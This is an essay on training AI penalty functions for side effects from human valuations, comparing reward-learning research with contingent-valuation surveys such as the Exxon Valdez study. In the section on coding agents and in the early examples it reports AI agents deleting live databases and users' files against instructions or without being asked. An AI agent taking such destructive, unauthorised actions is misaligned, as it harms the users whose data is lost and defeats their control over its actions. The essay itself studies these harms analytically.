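# Eliciting human valuations of AI side effects to train penalties

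## Side effects, penalties and surveys that price harm

An AI system can cause damage that its designers never thought to forbid. One way to prevent this is to ask people how bad the damage would be and train the system with a penalty based on their answers. This approach combines penalties from AI safety research with a survey method from environmental economics. Economists have used such surveys for some sixty years to ask people to put a money value on harm, and they have long disagreed about whether the answers mean anything.

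### What the task reward leaves out

An AI agent is a program that chooses its own actions to carry out a task. Designers commonly express the task as a *task reward*, a numerical score for how well the agent does it. An algorithm then searches for the behaviour that scores highest, ignoring anything the score leaves out. Suppose a household robot's task reward depends only on how quickly it crosses a room, and a vase stands on the shortest path. A detour would take longer and breaking the vase doesn't lower the score, so the highest-scoring route goes straight through the vase. The breakage is a *side effect*, an unintended, undesired change that an agent causes and that its task reward does not cover.

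*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes two real cases involving robot vacuum cleaners. One in Florida ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing the mess around the house. Another, in South Korea, locked onto the hair of a woman asleep on the floor. Both machines were doing their job, perhaps as well as their information allowed. Agents that work only on computers can also do damage outside their task. In July 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from Replit had deleted a live database after he had told it to make no changes.

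Designers cannot list all such harms in advance. The trouble with hair, as Saisubramanian and colleagues point out, came to light only once the product had reached Asia. Nor is it cheap to rewrite the task reward afterwards: the new version may do the job worse or bring new risks, so it needs exhaustive testing, and the product may have to come off the market meanwhile. For harms that are undesirable but not dangerous they describe a lighter remedy, which leaves the task reward alone and adds a *penalty function*, a learned function that gives each action a cost for its side effects. The agent then maximises

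task reward − penalty.

An agent can learn the penalty from human feedback, such as approvals, corrections or scores. Almost any penalty will stop an agent from breaking a vase it can easily go around, but the size of the penalty matters when the agent can't avoid a side effect without doing its task less well. If every road has puddles, for example, a self-driving car must either splash pedestrians or slow down, and someone has to decide how much delay is acceptable to keep pedestrians dry. Saisubramanian and colleagues conclude that the right balance depends on how much harm users will tolerate, so users have to be asked, and that it is hard to find when the task and the harm are measured in different units.

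Governments have the same difficulty with roads, dams and pollution. The economist Richard Carson, a leading defender of using surveys to resolve it, observes in *Contingent Valuation* (2012) that officials who decline to put a number on a harm value it anyway. If they leave it out of the analysis, they give it a value of zero, and if they ban the activity outright, they give it an infinite value. Similarly, a designer who sets no penalty for breaking the vase values that harm at zero, and one who absolutely bans the robot from touching vases gives it an infinite value. Designers usually need a number between the two.

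### The Exxon Valdez and the value of places people never visit

*Contingent valuation* is a survey method that asks people what they would pay, or accept, for a described change that has no market price. Carson, Mitchell and colleagues (2003) explain in *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use* that the name reflects how the values are contingent on the scenario the interviewer describes. The answers can measure either *willingness to pay* (WTP), the most a person would give up to obtain a benefit or prevent a harm, or *willingness to accept* (WTA), the least a person would take as compensation for allowing a harm or giving something up. For the owner of the vase, WTP is the most she would pay to make the robot go round, and WTA is the least she would accept to let it drive through.

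Economists first used the method in the early 1960s to value outdoor recreation in the Maine woods, according to Conversable Economist's *Contingent Valuation and the Deepwater Horizon Spill* (2018). It became a public controversy after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* struck a reef in Alaska's Prince William Sound on 24 March 1989 and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil. Scientists estimated that the spill killed between 75,000 and 150,000 birds.

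Some of the losses were fairly easy to price. A fisherman's lost catch has a market value, and economists can estimate the value of a ruined boating trip from what people ordinarily spend on such trips. But many Americans who had never been to Alaska, and never expected to go, also felt that they had lost something. Economists call this *passive-use value*, the value people place on a thing's existence or condition apart from any use they make of it. It doesn't show up in what people buy or where they travel, so the only way to measure it is to ask them. In 1989 a federal court held in *Ohio v. Department of the Interior* that governments could claim compensation for lost passive-use value under two existing pollution statutes.

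Alaska therefore paid for a survey as it prepared to sue. Its attorney general received the result, Carson, Mitchell and colleagues' *A Contingent Valuation Study of Lost Passive Use Values* (1992), in November of that year. The team had spent eighteen months developing the questionnaire, using focus groups and four pilot surveys. Interviewers then visited a random sample of households across the United States and completed interviews at about three quarters of the eligible ones. They spent almost half of each forty-minute interview explaining where the Sound is, what the oil did, how long the wildlife would take to recover, and how a proposed fleet of escort ships would prevent a second spill like the first over the next ten years. They then asked whether the respondent would vote for the escort ships if they cost the household a stated sum in a one-time extra federal tax.

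The tax varied at random between respondents. At $10, 67 per cent voted for the programme; at $30 and at $60 about half did, and at $120, 34 per cent did. Everyone then voted again, on a higher tax if they had said yes and a lower one if they had said no or "not sure". The two votes place each household's willingness to pay within a range, and a curve fitted to all the ranges gave a median of about $30. Multiplying that by the number of English-speaking households gave a total of $2.8 billion.

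The figure was a lower bound, as the researchers said, because they had usually chosen the option that would reduce the total. For example, they showed no photographs of oiled birds and counted "not sure" as a no. Their choice of the median over the mean mattered more, because a few households with high values pull the mean well above the median. When Carson and colleagues recalculated the total from the same answers with two different estimates of the mean, they got $4.87 billion and $7.19 billion, the higher of which is about two and a half times the original figure. A designer who turns survey answers into a penalty has to make the same kind of choice.

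Some evidence suggests that the answers were stable. Two years later the National Opinion Research Center, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, put the same questionnaire to a new national sample and obtained almost identical estimates. This rules out a fluke of timing or sampling, but both sets of answers could still be wrong in the same way.

For comparison, Carson cites an estimate by Jerry Hausman, Gregory Leonard and Daniel McFadden that cancelled recreation in the Sound caused a direct loss of $4 million. The passive-use figure is about 700 times larger. Alaska's claim therefore depended almost entirely on whether the survey was sound, since only a survey could detect passive-use losses. Exxon had already spent more than $2 billion on response and restoration when it settled with the state and federal governments for another $1 billion in damages and restitution, and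 no court ruled on the survey.

After the settlement, Exxon held a conference to present the research it had sponsored for the case. Hausman edited the proceedings, whose overall conclusion was that contingent valuation is unreliable. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the federal agency that had to write the rules for assessing damage from future oil spills, responded by appointing a panel of five economists and a survey researcher, chaired by the Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow.

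In *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993) expected surveys to overstate what people would really pay. They worried that respondents forget how many other causes might ask for their money, and that some answers express the "warm glow" of supporting a good cause more than a value for the thing described. Worse, nobody can check passive-use values against behaviour, because no behaviour reveals them. The panel nevertheless rejected the view that the answers contain no information. Its strict guidelines included interviews in person where possible, a yes-or-no vote on a stated cost, a reminder of comparable resources that remain undamaged, and a preference for asking about willingness to pay rather than willingness to accept compensation. Willingness to accept is the correct measure in principle for damage already done, but the panel feared that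 people would name unrealistically high sums. It concluded that studies following the guidelines could be "reliable enough to be the starting point of a judicial process of damage assessment".

The phrase "starting point" is an important qualification. The panel said it did not expect a survey to set the damages within narrow limits. It expected the two sides to bring expert witnesses and argue over the figure before a judge or jury, who would decide how far to trust it. It also saw no mechanical way to correct the survey answers for bias.

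### Who paid for the research

The research on both sides came out of litigation. Alaska, which stood to collect damages from Exxon, funded the survey, and Exxon funded the critics. Maas and Svorenčík (2017) remark in *Fraught with Controversy*, their history of the economists' work on the case, that such consulting mostly stays hidden. John Whitehead, an economist who was finishing his dissertation on contingent valuation when the tanker ran aground, recalls in *They doth protest too much, methinks* (2024) that the researchers Exxon funded were extremely negative about the method, although some had seemed fairly optimistic before the spill.

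The pattern repeated after BP's Deepwater Horizon well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010. Economists working for the government trustees of the Gulf's natural resources ran another national survey and estimated that American households would pay at least $17.2 billion to prevent the same injuries in the future. The 2016 settlement included $8.8 billion for damage to natural resources. BP paid for most of a book of studies critical of such surveys, which McFadden edited with Kenneth Train. According to Whitehead, the only chapter BP did not fund was McFadden's own, *Stated preference methods and their applicability to environmental use and non-use valuations* (2017).

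Whitehead is not a neutral source, since he discloses in *Review of Contingent Valuation of Environmental Goods* (2024) that he worked for the State of Florida on a survey to support its claim against BP. He also says there that the reviewed book's main purpose was to discredit the method. Hausman, a critic, reports in *Contingent Valuation* (2012) that he began as a doubter with some hope for the method, but came to think it "hopeless" after millions of dollars of research, most of it government-funded. Because researchers' conclusions match their sponsors' interests so closely, knowing who sponsored a study is little help in deciding whether its findings are right, and readers have to judge it by its questions, sample and numbers.

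### A flower bed and a five-dollar shortcut

In a much smaller case, a delivery robot carries parcels through a housing estate. It usually follows the pavement, but it could take a shortcut across a flower bed that the residents share. The shortcut saves the customer $5 a trip, and each crossing crushes some of the plants. The task reward includes the $5 saving but not the damage to the plants. With a penalty of *p* dollars per crossing, the shortcut adds 5 − *p* to the robot's score, so the robot takes it when *p* is below 5 and keeps to the pavement when *p* is above 5.

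Like Prince William Sound, the flower bed is not for sale, and some residents who never sit beside it are still glad that it is there. Because they all share the loss, the penalty should add up what the bed is worth to each of them, much as Alaska's total added up households. If forty households share the bed and would pay 10 cents each, on average, to prevent one crossing, the penalty is $4 and the robot drives over the flowers. At 15 cents each, the penalty is $6 and the robot goes round. Most people could not reliably detect a five-cent difference in their own feelings about a flower bed, yet that difference decides the route of every delivery. A much larger error can leave the route unchanged. If the true total is $60 and the survey yields $30, the robot still keeps to the pavement.

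The NOAA panel took for granted that a judge could hear why a figure is probably too high and discount it. The robot subtracts whatever number it has on every trip, so any correction has to be made before the robot is given the number.

Survey answers about the value of a harm may need a lot of correction. People may put one value on a harm when they price it alone and another when it appears in a list (the embedding effect), or name much the same sum for a small harm as for one a hundred times larger (scope insensitivity). They tend to demand more to accept a loss than they would pay to prevent it. Some refuse to price the harm, or answer with zero or an enormous sum to make a point, which economists call a protest response. Many say they would pay more than they do pay when real money is involved (hypothetical bias). Since no outside measure of passive-use value exists, Arrow and colleagues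 held that the answers should at least be consistent with one another. Whether people's answers meet that standard, or can come close enough under better questions, bears directly on whether they can supply the penalty for the robot at the edge of the flower bed.

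## How an agent learns a penalty from human feedback

The flower bed example needed a price for only one action, but a working robot needs a penalty for every action in every situation it might meet, which is too many for people to set one by one. Researchers therefore ask people to judge a sample of actions and train a program to predict the rest. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) describes one such method in detail, and an expanded version with the same title (2026) tests it with people and a real robot arm. The robot picks situations to ask about, collects a person's judgements, turns them into labels of "no harm", "mild harm" or "severe harm", learns to predict those labels in other situations, and converts each label into a number.

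### The task as a decision process

The method describes the robot's world as a *Markov decision process*, the standard mathematical model of sequential decisions. It consists of a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A*, a function *T* that gives the probability of reaching each new state after an action, and a task reward *R_T*. For the delivery robot, a state might record its position and the surface under its wheels. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. A *policy* assigns an action to each state, and standard algorithms find the policy with the highest expected total reward.

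The robot starts with no knowledge of the true penalty function, *R_N*, and learns an estimate of it, *R̂_N*, from feedback. It then looks for the best policy under a combined reward:

R(s, a) = θ1·R_T(s, a) + θ2·R̂_N(s, a)

Here *s* is a state, *a* is an action, and the penalty enters the formula as a negative number. The weights θ1 and θ2 set how much the agent prioritizes the task relative to avoiding harm. Designers fix these weights in advance. Anand and Saisubramanian set both to 1 in all their experiments, which gives the simple "task reward − penalty".

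Because each penalty applies to one action in one state, the formula only fits harm that appears at once and adds up step by step. It can't capture the harm to a lawn that survives one crossing a day but dies after ten, since no single crossing does the damage. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) acknowledges this limit in an earlier method of the same kind.

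### What the person does and what the robot records

Anand and Saisubramanian consider seven feedback formats, which differ in how much work they require from the person and in what the robot infers from an answer.

| Format | What the person does | What the robot records |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Says yes or no to single actions | Yes: no harm. No: severe harm |
| Annotated approval | Also says whether a rejected action is mild or severe | The stated severity |
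| Correction | Watches the robot and substitutes a better action when needed | The substitute: no harm. Every other action in that state: severe harm |
| Annotated correction | Also gives the severity of the robot's own action | The stated severity |
| Ranking | Picks the safer of two actions | The pick: no harm. The other: severe harm |
| Demonstration | Shows a safe action | The robot's planned action: no harm if it matches, severe harm if it doesn't |
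| Gaze | Looks at the scene while a tracker records where | Actions whose outcomes line up with the gaze: no harm. The rest: severe harm |

They assume that feedback is "immediate and accurate, when available", but the recording rules can turn an accurate answer into a false label. If the robot asks a person to rank two harmless moves, the person has to pick one, and the robot records the other as severely harmful. If both moves are harmful, the robot records one as harmless. Corrections can cause similar errors, because a state may offer several acceptable actions and the robot treats all but one as severely harmful. Some of these errors may average out with enough answers from similar states, but a systematic error will not.

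Without an annotation, the robot cannot tell a mild harm from a severe one, so it assumes the harm is severe. Saisubramanian and colleagues (2022) also assumed the worst, giving every rejected action the largest penalty in the problem. They also tested an ideal format in which the person states the exact penalty for each action the robot asks about. This format adds no bias, but they called it unrealistic because people find exact penalties hard to specify and may get them wrong. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) does include numerical ratings, in which a person scores a stretch of behaviour between fixed limits. A designer could also ask for amounts of money.

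### Choosing what to ask

People tire of answering questions, so the robot tries to ask about the states it can learn most from. It first groups states with similar features into clusters. In a simulated city where the robot can cross concrete, dry grass or grass with puddles, each surface forms one cluster. The robot asks about at least one state from each cluster, then asks more about the clusters where its predictions have been worst.

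To measure how bad a prediction was, the method uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of proportions lies from another:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(l)·log( p(l) / q(l) )

The sum runs over the three labels *l*, where *p* is the proportions in the person's feedback and *q* is the proportions the robot predicted. *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* gives the example of a state with four possible actions. The robot predicted that all four were harmless, so its proportions for no, mild and severe harm were (1, 0, 0). A person then rejects one action, and the proportions in the feedback become (0.75, 0, 0.25). The mismatch raises the weight of that cluster in the next round. The divergence here is infinite because the robot gave zero probability to a label that appeared in the feedback, so a working program has to add a small constant. Had the robot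 predicted (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), the divergence would have been about 0.27.

Comparing proportions can miss a complete disagreement between the robot and the person. If the robot predicts severe harm from turning left and none from turning right, and the person reports the reverse, the proportions are identical and the divergence is zero. The robot then has no reason to ask about that state again, even though both of its predictions are wrong.

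The choice of format weighs what the robot has learned from each against the trouble it causes. In the 2024 version, the robot picks the format *f* with the highest value of

ψ(f) / ( V_f·C(f) ) + √( log t / (n_f + ε) )

where ψ(f) is the probability that the person will answer in that format, C(f) is the effort it takes, *t* is the number of the current round and n_f is how often the format has already brought an answer. The constant ε prevents division by zero. The square root is largest for formats the robot has seldom used, so it keeps trying them. V_f is the divergence between the feedback and the robot's predictions after training on it. Anand and Saisubramanian call this the information gain, though a format scores better under this formula when the remaining divergence is small. Questioning stops when the budget runs out or, in the 2026 version, when the divergence falls below a threshold.

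### From a few labels to a penalty everywhere

The collected labels cover only the states the robot asked about. To predict labels for other states, the researchers train a *random forest*, a large set of decision trees that each predict a label and then vote. Its inputs are only a few features of a state. In the simulated city, these are the surface and whether there is a puddle, so a judgement about one patch of dry grass also applies to every other patch of dry grass.

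Learning a penalty from feedback fails if the robot's description of the world leaves out whatever makes the action harmful. Saisubramanian and colleagues tested a robot that dirtied a rug by pushing a box across it, and then removed the type of floor from its state description. Even careful answers were then contradictory, because the robot could not distinguish rug from bare floor, and it avoided harm less well.

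Finally, each predicted label becomes a penalty of 0 for no harm, 5 for mild harm or 10 for severe harm. The designers chose these values. The human feedback determines which actions receive which label, but the people giving it aren't asked whether a severe harm is twice as bad as a mild one. The 2026 version already treats the labels as evenly spaced before this step, because it codes them as 0, 1 and 2 and tunes the classifier to minimise its average squared error on those codes.

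In *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021) set the penalty for driving fast through a shallow pothole at 2 and through a deep one at 5. They counted filling a pothole as a loss of 2 on the same scale. If one car passes once, filling a shallow pothole has no net benefit, and filling a deep one has a net benefit of 3. If they had set the penalty for shallow potholes at 5, both repairs would have been worthwhile.

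A penalty also sets how much task reward the agent will give up to avoid a harm. Each move in the simulated city reduces the reward by 1, so with a penalty of 5 for damaging a square of grass, the robot will go up to five moves out of its way to avoid it. The delivery robot's task reward is in dollars, so a resident's description of the harm becomes a dollar penalty even though she never mentions money. If she calls the crossing "mild", the penalty is $5, which exactly cancels the saving. If she calls it "severe", the penalty is $10 and the robot stays on the pavement.

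The ratio between the penalties also affects the robot's choices. A robot might have to choose between two routes of equal length, one causing three mild harms and the other a single severe harm. If the penalty is 5 for a mild harm and 10 for a severe one, the routes' total penalties are 15 and 10, so the robot takes the route with the severe harm. If the designers raise the severe penalty to 50, the totals become 15 and 50, and the robot takes the other route. The labels are the same in both cases, and they establish only that a severe harm is worse than a mild one. Any severe penalty above 5 fits those labels, but the robot avoids the severe harm only if that penalty is above 15.

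A third route adds a further complication. It causes no harm but is 18 moves longer than the others.

| Penalties for no, mild and severe harm | Three mild harms | One severe harm | Harmless detour | Route the robot takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 5 / 10 | 15 | 10 | 18 | One severe harm |
| 0 / 5 / 50 | 15 | 50 | 18 | Three mild harms |
| 0 / 10 / 20 | 30 | 20 | 18 | Harmless detour |

A designer could double penalties of 0, 5 and 10 to 0, 10 and 20, keeping their ratio the same, by raising θ2 from 1 to 2. The labels provide neither the ratio, which determines which harm the robot chooses, nor the overall scale, which determines how much of the task it gives up to avoid harm altogether.

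Plain approval makes the first row worse. It counts every harmful action as severe, so the route with three mild harms incurs a penalty of 30, while the route with the severe harm incurs only 10. Assuming the worst about every rejected action therefore strengthens the case for the most harmful one. Saisubramanian and colleagues found a related effect in their box-pushing simulations. When the robot could not avoid harm entirely, a strict approval format did less well because it could not separate mild harms from severe ones.

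### What the experiments tested

Anand and Saisubramanian tested the method in four simulated settings: the city, a room with vases, a box-pushing task and the Atari game *Freeway*, in which a chicken crosses a busy road. They compared it with simpler ways of choosing questions and with a rival method that picks the feedback format based on how reliable the person seems. Penalties under their method were similar to or lower than those under the alternatives.

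Avoiding harm made the robot slower at its task. In the city, the robot that ignored harm reached its goal at an average cost of 36.1, compared with 49.2 for the robot trained on feedback and 51.4 for one that knew the true penalties from the start. In the room with vases, the costs were 36.0, 63.0 and 54.5 respectively. The trained robot's cost there was 75 per cent higher than that of the robot that ignored harm, and also higher than that of the robot that knew the penalties. Anand and Saisubramanian describe the overall effect on the task as not substantial, but whether a householder would agree depends on how much she values the vases.

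Used alone, corrections prevented harm with the least feedback, but they require someone to watch the robot constantly. Approval needed many more answers, and adding severity annotations made little difference to its performance. Combining formats usually helped, but the best order varied. Demonstrations worked better before corrections in the box-pushing task and after them in the room with vases.

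In three of the four settings, a program stood in for the person and chose at random among actions that were all truly safe, so the feedback was assumed to be accurate. The success measure also adds up harms using the designers' own values of 5 and 10. The simulations therefore show that the robot can recover labels from a reliable source, but they don't show whether people are reliable or whether 5 and 10 are sensible values.

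The 2026 version also reports a study in which 30 people aged 18 to 72 trained a robot arm. The arm had to carry a plush toy and a rigid white box to two bins without hitting the objects on the table. Each participant trained it under four schemes for choosing questions, and gave feedback through approval, correction, ranking and demonstration. The average penalty was 3.83 under the full method, 5.00 under the rival method, 10.50 when the robot asked only for demonstrations and 11.55 when it chose its states at random.

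The full method has a large advantage over random states and demonstrations alone. Its advantage over the rival method is 1.17, slightly less than the standard error of 1.21 on the full method's average, so the results from 30 people don't show which of the two is better. Participants found approval the least work, rating its load at 2.11 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.62 for demonstration.

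None of the four formats let participants say how bad a collision was. The researchers had already decided that hitting something fragile was severe with the box but mild with the toy, and that hitting something sturdy with the box was mild. After a pilot study, they also added examples of safe and harmful movements to the instructions. The participants were therefore teaching the robot a standard of harm that the researchers had largely given them. *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* warns that biased feedback can mislead the robot into causing harm, and describes detecting and correcting such biases as an open problem.

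### Slack as a price in units of the task

The method of Saisubramanian and colleagues avoids part of the difficulty by dropping the weighted sum. The designer ranks the two objectives, with the task first, and allows a *slack* δ, the largest loss of expected task reward the user will accept to reduce side effects. The agent works out the highest expected reward it could get on the task alone, keeps the policies within δ of that, and chooses the one with the lowest penalty.

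In economic terms, the slack is a willingness to pay, measured in units of the task. Someone who lets a robot take up to six minutes longer to push a box around a rug is willing to give up that much time to keep the rug clean. People may find minutes easier to judge than abstract penalty points, and the method doesn't have to convert dirt into time.

It also makes the overall scale of the penalties irrelevant. With a slack of 10 moves, the robot in the table can't take the 18-move detour under any of the three sets of penalties, so it chooses between the two harmful routes. Doubling both penalties no longer affects that choice, but changing their ratio still can. The robot causes the severe harm at 0/5/10 and 0/10/20, and the three mild harms at 0/5/50.

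Saisubramanian and colleagues give a procedure for finding the smallest slack that prevents all harm. It computes the best expected task reward with and without the harmful actions, and takes the difference. If the robot can't finish its task without those actions, the slack is infinite. For the delivery robot the procedure gives $5, the saving it loses by keeping to the pavement. Only the user can say whether sparing the flowers is worth $5 to her. When harm is unavoidable, or avoiding it loses more reward than the user tolerates, she has to set the slack herself.

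In the simulations, the required slack was usually within 15 per cent of the cost of the task, and it was set to 15 per cent when harm was unavoidable. Allowing more slack tended to reduce the harm. However, the robot will use all of its slack even for a trivial reduction in harm. In one example, a slack of a quarter of the task's value leaves an expected penalty of 3, while a slack of half removes the penalty. If the user allows half, the robot will remove the penalty even if she thinks doing so is not worth another quarter of the task's value.

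Using slack also requires deciding whom to ask. The customer who ordered the parcel loses the $5, and the residents lose the flowers. If the customer sets the slack, it measures how much she would pay to protect other people's flowers, which may be close to nothing.

### How much harm users say they tolerate

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein surveyed people about a household robot and a self-driving car. They recruited 500 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, invited 300 of them to the main survey and kept 180 valid responses for each product. About 77 per cent would tolerate a cleaning robot that sprayed water on the wall. For the car, 88 per cent would tolerate a bumpy ride over potholes, but only 57 per cent would tolerate hard braking at stop signs. Average tolerance on a scale from 1 to 5 was 3.06 for the robot and 3.17 for the car.

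People were less tolerant of more serious harms, which is some evidence that they thought about the question. But their answers can't be used to set a slack, because a passenger who tolerates a bumpy ride hasn't said how many minutes she would give up for a smooth one.

The survey's questions about remedies came closer to putting a price on side effects. About 74 per cent of respondents were willing to put down a protective sheet for the household robot, and 64 per cent of those, or just under half of all respondents, would buy it for $10 if the manufacturer did not supply it. For the car, 62 per cent were willing to buy a $50 sensor that detects potholes and limits its speed. This is small-scale contingent valuation, but with one price for each product, whereas Alaska's survey used four. The answers show roughly how many people say they would pay $10 for the sheet, but not how many would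 pay $5 or $40.

About half the respondents in each survey said that side effects would not affect their trust in the product. Another 34 per cent in the robot survey and 43 per cent in the car survey said they might lose trust if the problem persisted. Anand and Saisubramanian also cite a separate survey of 183 people by Saisubramanian, Roberts and Zilberstein (2021), in which users were generally willing to give feedback in more than one format. That supports mixing formats, but users who are willing to answer may not answer consistently.

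### Penalties that ask nobody

Some researchers try to do without human judgements by using *impact measures*, which penalise change itself. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) subtracts β·*d* from the task reward, where *d* measures how far the agent has moved the world from a baseline, such as the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing.

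*Relative reachability* compares how easily the agent could reach each possible state from the baseline and from the present state. The penalty is the average reduction in reachability. Breaking a vase makes every state with that vase intact unreachable, and breaking a second makes more states unreachable, which raises the penalty. This improves on a simpler measure that checks only whether the agent can return to the baseline. Under that measure, any irreversible act receives the maximum penalty, so an agent that has broken one vase has no reason to avoid breaking others.

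*Attainable utility*, a measure from Alexander Turner and colleagues, replaces the states with a set of arbitrary goals. It averages the change in the agent's ability to pursue each goal, counting gains as well as losses.

Choosing β still depends on human values. Krakovna and colleagues contrast a robot that would break a vase to save a few steps with one that must break eggs to make an omelette. Both acts are irreversible. Someone who knows what vases and omelettes are worth has to find a β high enough to outweigh the saved steps but low enough to permit the omelette. Averaging over states also involves a judgement, since it counts all states equally. In a model that records each plant only as standing or gone, a gardening robot receives the same penalty for pulling up a weed as for pulling up a tulip.

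Saisubramanian and colleagues note in their 2020 overview that impact measures can penalise changes people don't mind, and that relative reachability is hard to apply beyond small grid worlds. Impact measures may still be useful for harms nobody has thought to ask about, because they don't require a list of harms.

### Coding agents and deleted files

Commercial coding agents work on real computers, where a single command can erase years of work, and their developers have begun to train them to avoid particular kinds of damage. The system card, or safety report, for OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) has a section on avoiding "data-destructive actions". The card for GPT-5.2-Codex that December has a section with the same title (OpenAI, 2025), and the card for GPT-5.3-Codex lists the subject under safety training applied to the model itself.

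That training also covers conflicting edits, according to a summary by the vendor OwnYourAI. The summary reports that scores for avoiding destructive actions rose from 0.66 for GPT-5-Codex to 0.88 for GPT-5.3-Codex (higher is better). An overall score like this can track progress, but it doesn't show how bad losing a customer database is compared with losing a draft.

The problem continued in July 2026, when users reported that a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had deleted their data. Vaughan (2026) collects several cases in *The Agentic Blast Radius*. The entrepreneur Matt Shumer lost nearly every file on his Mac during a cleanup task, and the developer Bruno Lemos lost a production database after the model ran destructive tests without being asked. Vaughan adds that in every reported case the user had given the agent full access to the machine, with no sandbox.

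Vaughan reports that OpenAI had classed unauthorised destructive actions as "severity-3" misalignment in its preview system card that June. Numbered levels give the same kind of information as "mild" or "severe", though they look more exact. Level 3 is worse than level 2, but the numbers don't show by how much.

According to the technology blog 0dev, OpenAI responded by adding automated checks on high-risk deletion commands and more safety training through reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning uses numerical rewards, so this training also has to assign a number to deleting a file.

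## Why rankings are not enough to set a penalty

Much of the feedback that developers use to train AI systems consists of rankings, in which a person sees two outcomes and picks the better one. This feedback is *ordinal*, meaning that it records which outcome is better but not by how much. *Cardinal* feedback also records how much better, on a scale where differences have meaning, such as dollars or minutes.

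Suppose every resident of the housing estate says that an intact flower bed is better than a crushed one. That answer is consistent with a penalty of 10 cents per crossing and with a penalty of $1,000. But the delivery robot would drive over the flowers at 10 cents and stay on the pavement at $1,000. Asking more residents doesn't help, because they all give the same answer.

Rankings are also not enough when outcomes are uncertain. In an example from *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), an agent can take a safe action with a reward of 0, or a risky one with an even chance of gaining *r* or losing 10. The gain ranks first, the safe result second and the loss last whether *r* is 1 or 100, but the risk is worth taking only if *r* is above 10.

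### Inferring strength from how often people agree

Developers who train chatbots on rankings usually estimate strength of preference indirectly, with the *Bradley–Terry model*. It assumes that people choose less consistently when two options are close in value:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here *r* is the reward, or value, of each option. Turning the formula round gives the difference in reward from *p*, the share of choices that go to A:

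r(A) − r(B) = ln( p / (1 − p) )

If people choose A 75 per cent of the time, the difference is ln 3, or about 1.1. At 90 per cent it is ln 9, or about 2.2, so that preference counts as twice as strong in the model.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that unlimited comparisons do reveal differences in reward if people's mistakes follow this formula. A designer learns less from people who make no mistakes, because their comparisons reveal only the order. Skalse and colleagues warn that their result depends heavily on the exact form of the errors.

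Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give a case where the inference fails. In one pair of chatbot replies, the only difference is an obvious spelling error. In another, one reply gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone rejects both the misspelt reply and the dangerous one. If each loses 99 per cent of its comparisons, the formula gives a difference of about 4.6 for both pairs, and if each loses every comparison, the difference is infinite for both. How often people agree shows how easy the choice was, which can have little to do with how much it matters. Almost everyone would prefer an intact flower bed to one with a single broken stem or one that a robot had flattened.

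Estimating a frequency also takes repeated comparisons, which developers rarely have. Whitfill and Slocum note that a typical dataset compares each pair of replies once. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) reports that the January 2024 dataset from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between chatbots' answers, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users. That averages fewer than three votes per user, so developers pool votes from different people.

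Pooling different people's choices can make the worse option win. Say nine residents want their parcels quickly and prefer the shortcut by 1 unit each, while a keen gardener prefers the pavement by 10. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, each of the nine votes for the shortcut 73 per cent of the time and the gardener almost never does. The shortcut wins about 66 per cent of the votes, even though the group gains 9 units from it and loses 10.

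Aiyer and Shao prove that asking each person to repeat the same comparison can solve this. The number of repeats needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap in average value between any two options. Halving Δ therefore adds a fixed number of repeats, whereas with a simpler way of averaging the answers it roughly quadruples the number needed. The proof assumes that people answer a repeated question afresh each time, but real people remember their earlier answers. It also assumes that everyone's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with the same known sensitivity to differences in value. *MixDPO* (2026) points out that standard training methods similarly apply one fixed sensitivity to every example. The spelling error and the medical advice violate the assumption of a fixed sensitivity, because people choose with equal confidence in both cases.

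### An impossibility proof with two prompts

Whitfill and Slocum prove a more general limit. They consider a developer choosing among the models that training could produce. Training tends to improve some replies at the expense of others. In one of their runs, the model scored worse at the end of training than at the start on 27 per cent of the 100 test examples they tracked. The developer therefore has to decide which replies matter most.

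Their theorem concerns algorithms that receive only rankings of replies to the same prompt. No such algorithm can select the developer's favourite model for every possible set of preferences and every set of available models. The proof needs just two models and two prompts:

1. Model 1 gives the better answer to a medical question, and model 2 writes the better poem.
2. One possible developer cares more about the medical answer and prefers model 1. Another cares more about the poem and prefers model 2.
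3. Both developers agree on which medical answer is better and which poem is better, so they give the algorithm identical rankings.
4. The algorithm must return the same model to both, and one of them gets the wrong model.

More rankings of the same kind don't help, because the two developers would agree on all of them. The same problem arises when a robot must choose between a route that crushes flowers and one that splashes a pedestrian. Residents may all agree that flowers are better intact and pedestrians better dry, but still disagree about which route the robot should take.

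The theorem has a narrower scope than the paper's subtitle, "Why Alignment Needs Cardinal Human Feedback", suggests. A developer could identify the better of the two models by ranking the complete models directly, which is also ordinal feedback. Whitfill and Slocum object that this is impractical, because a person might need weeks to decide which of two real chatbots is better overall. The theorem also doesn't show how often rankings lead to the wrong choice, which experiments would have to measure.

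### Asking what a better reply is worth

Instead of a ranking, Whitfill and Slocum ask people for their willingness to pay to replace the worse reply with the better one. If a labeller names an amount *w* for moving from reply *y* to reply *y′* on prompt *x*, training minimises the squared error

( r(x, y′) − r(x, y) − w )²

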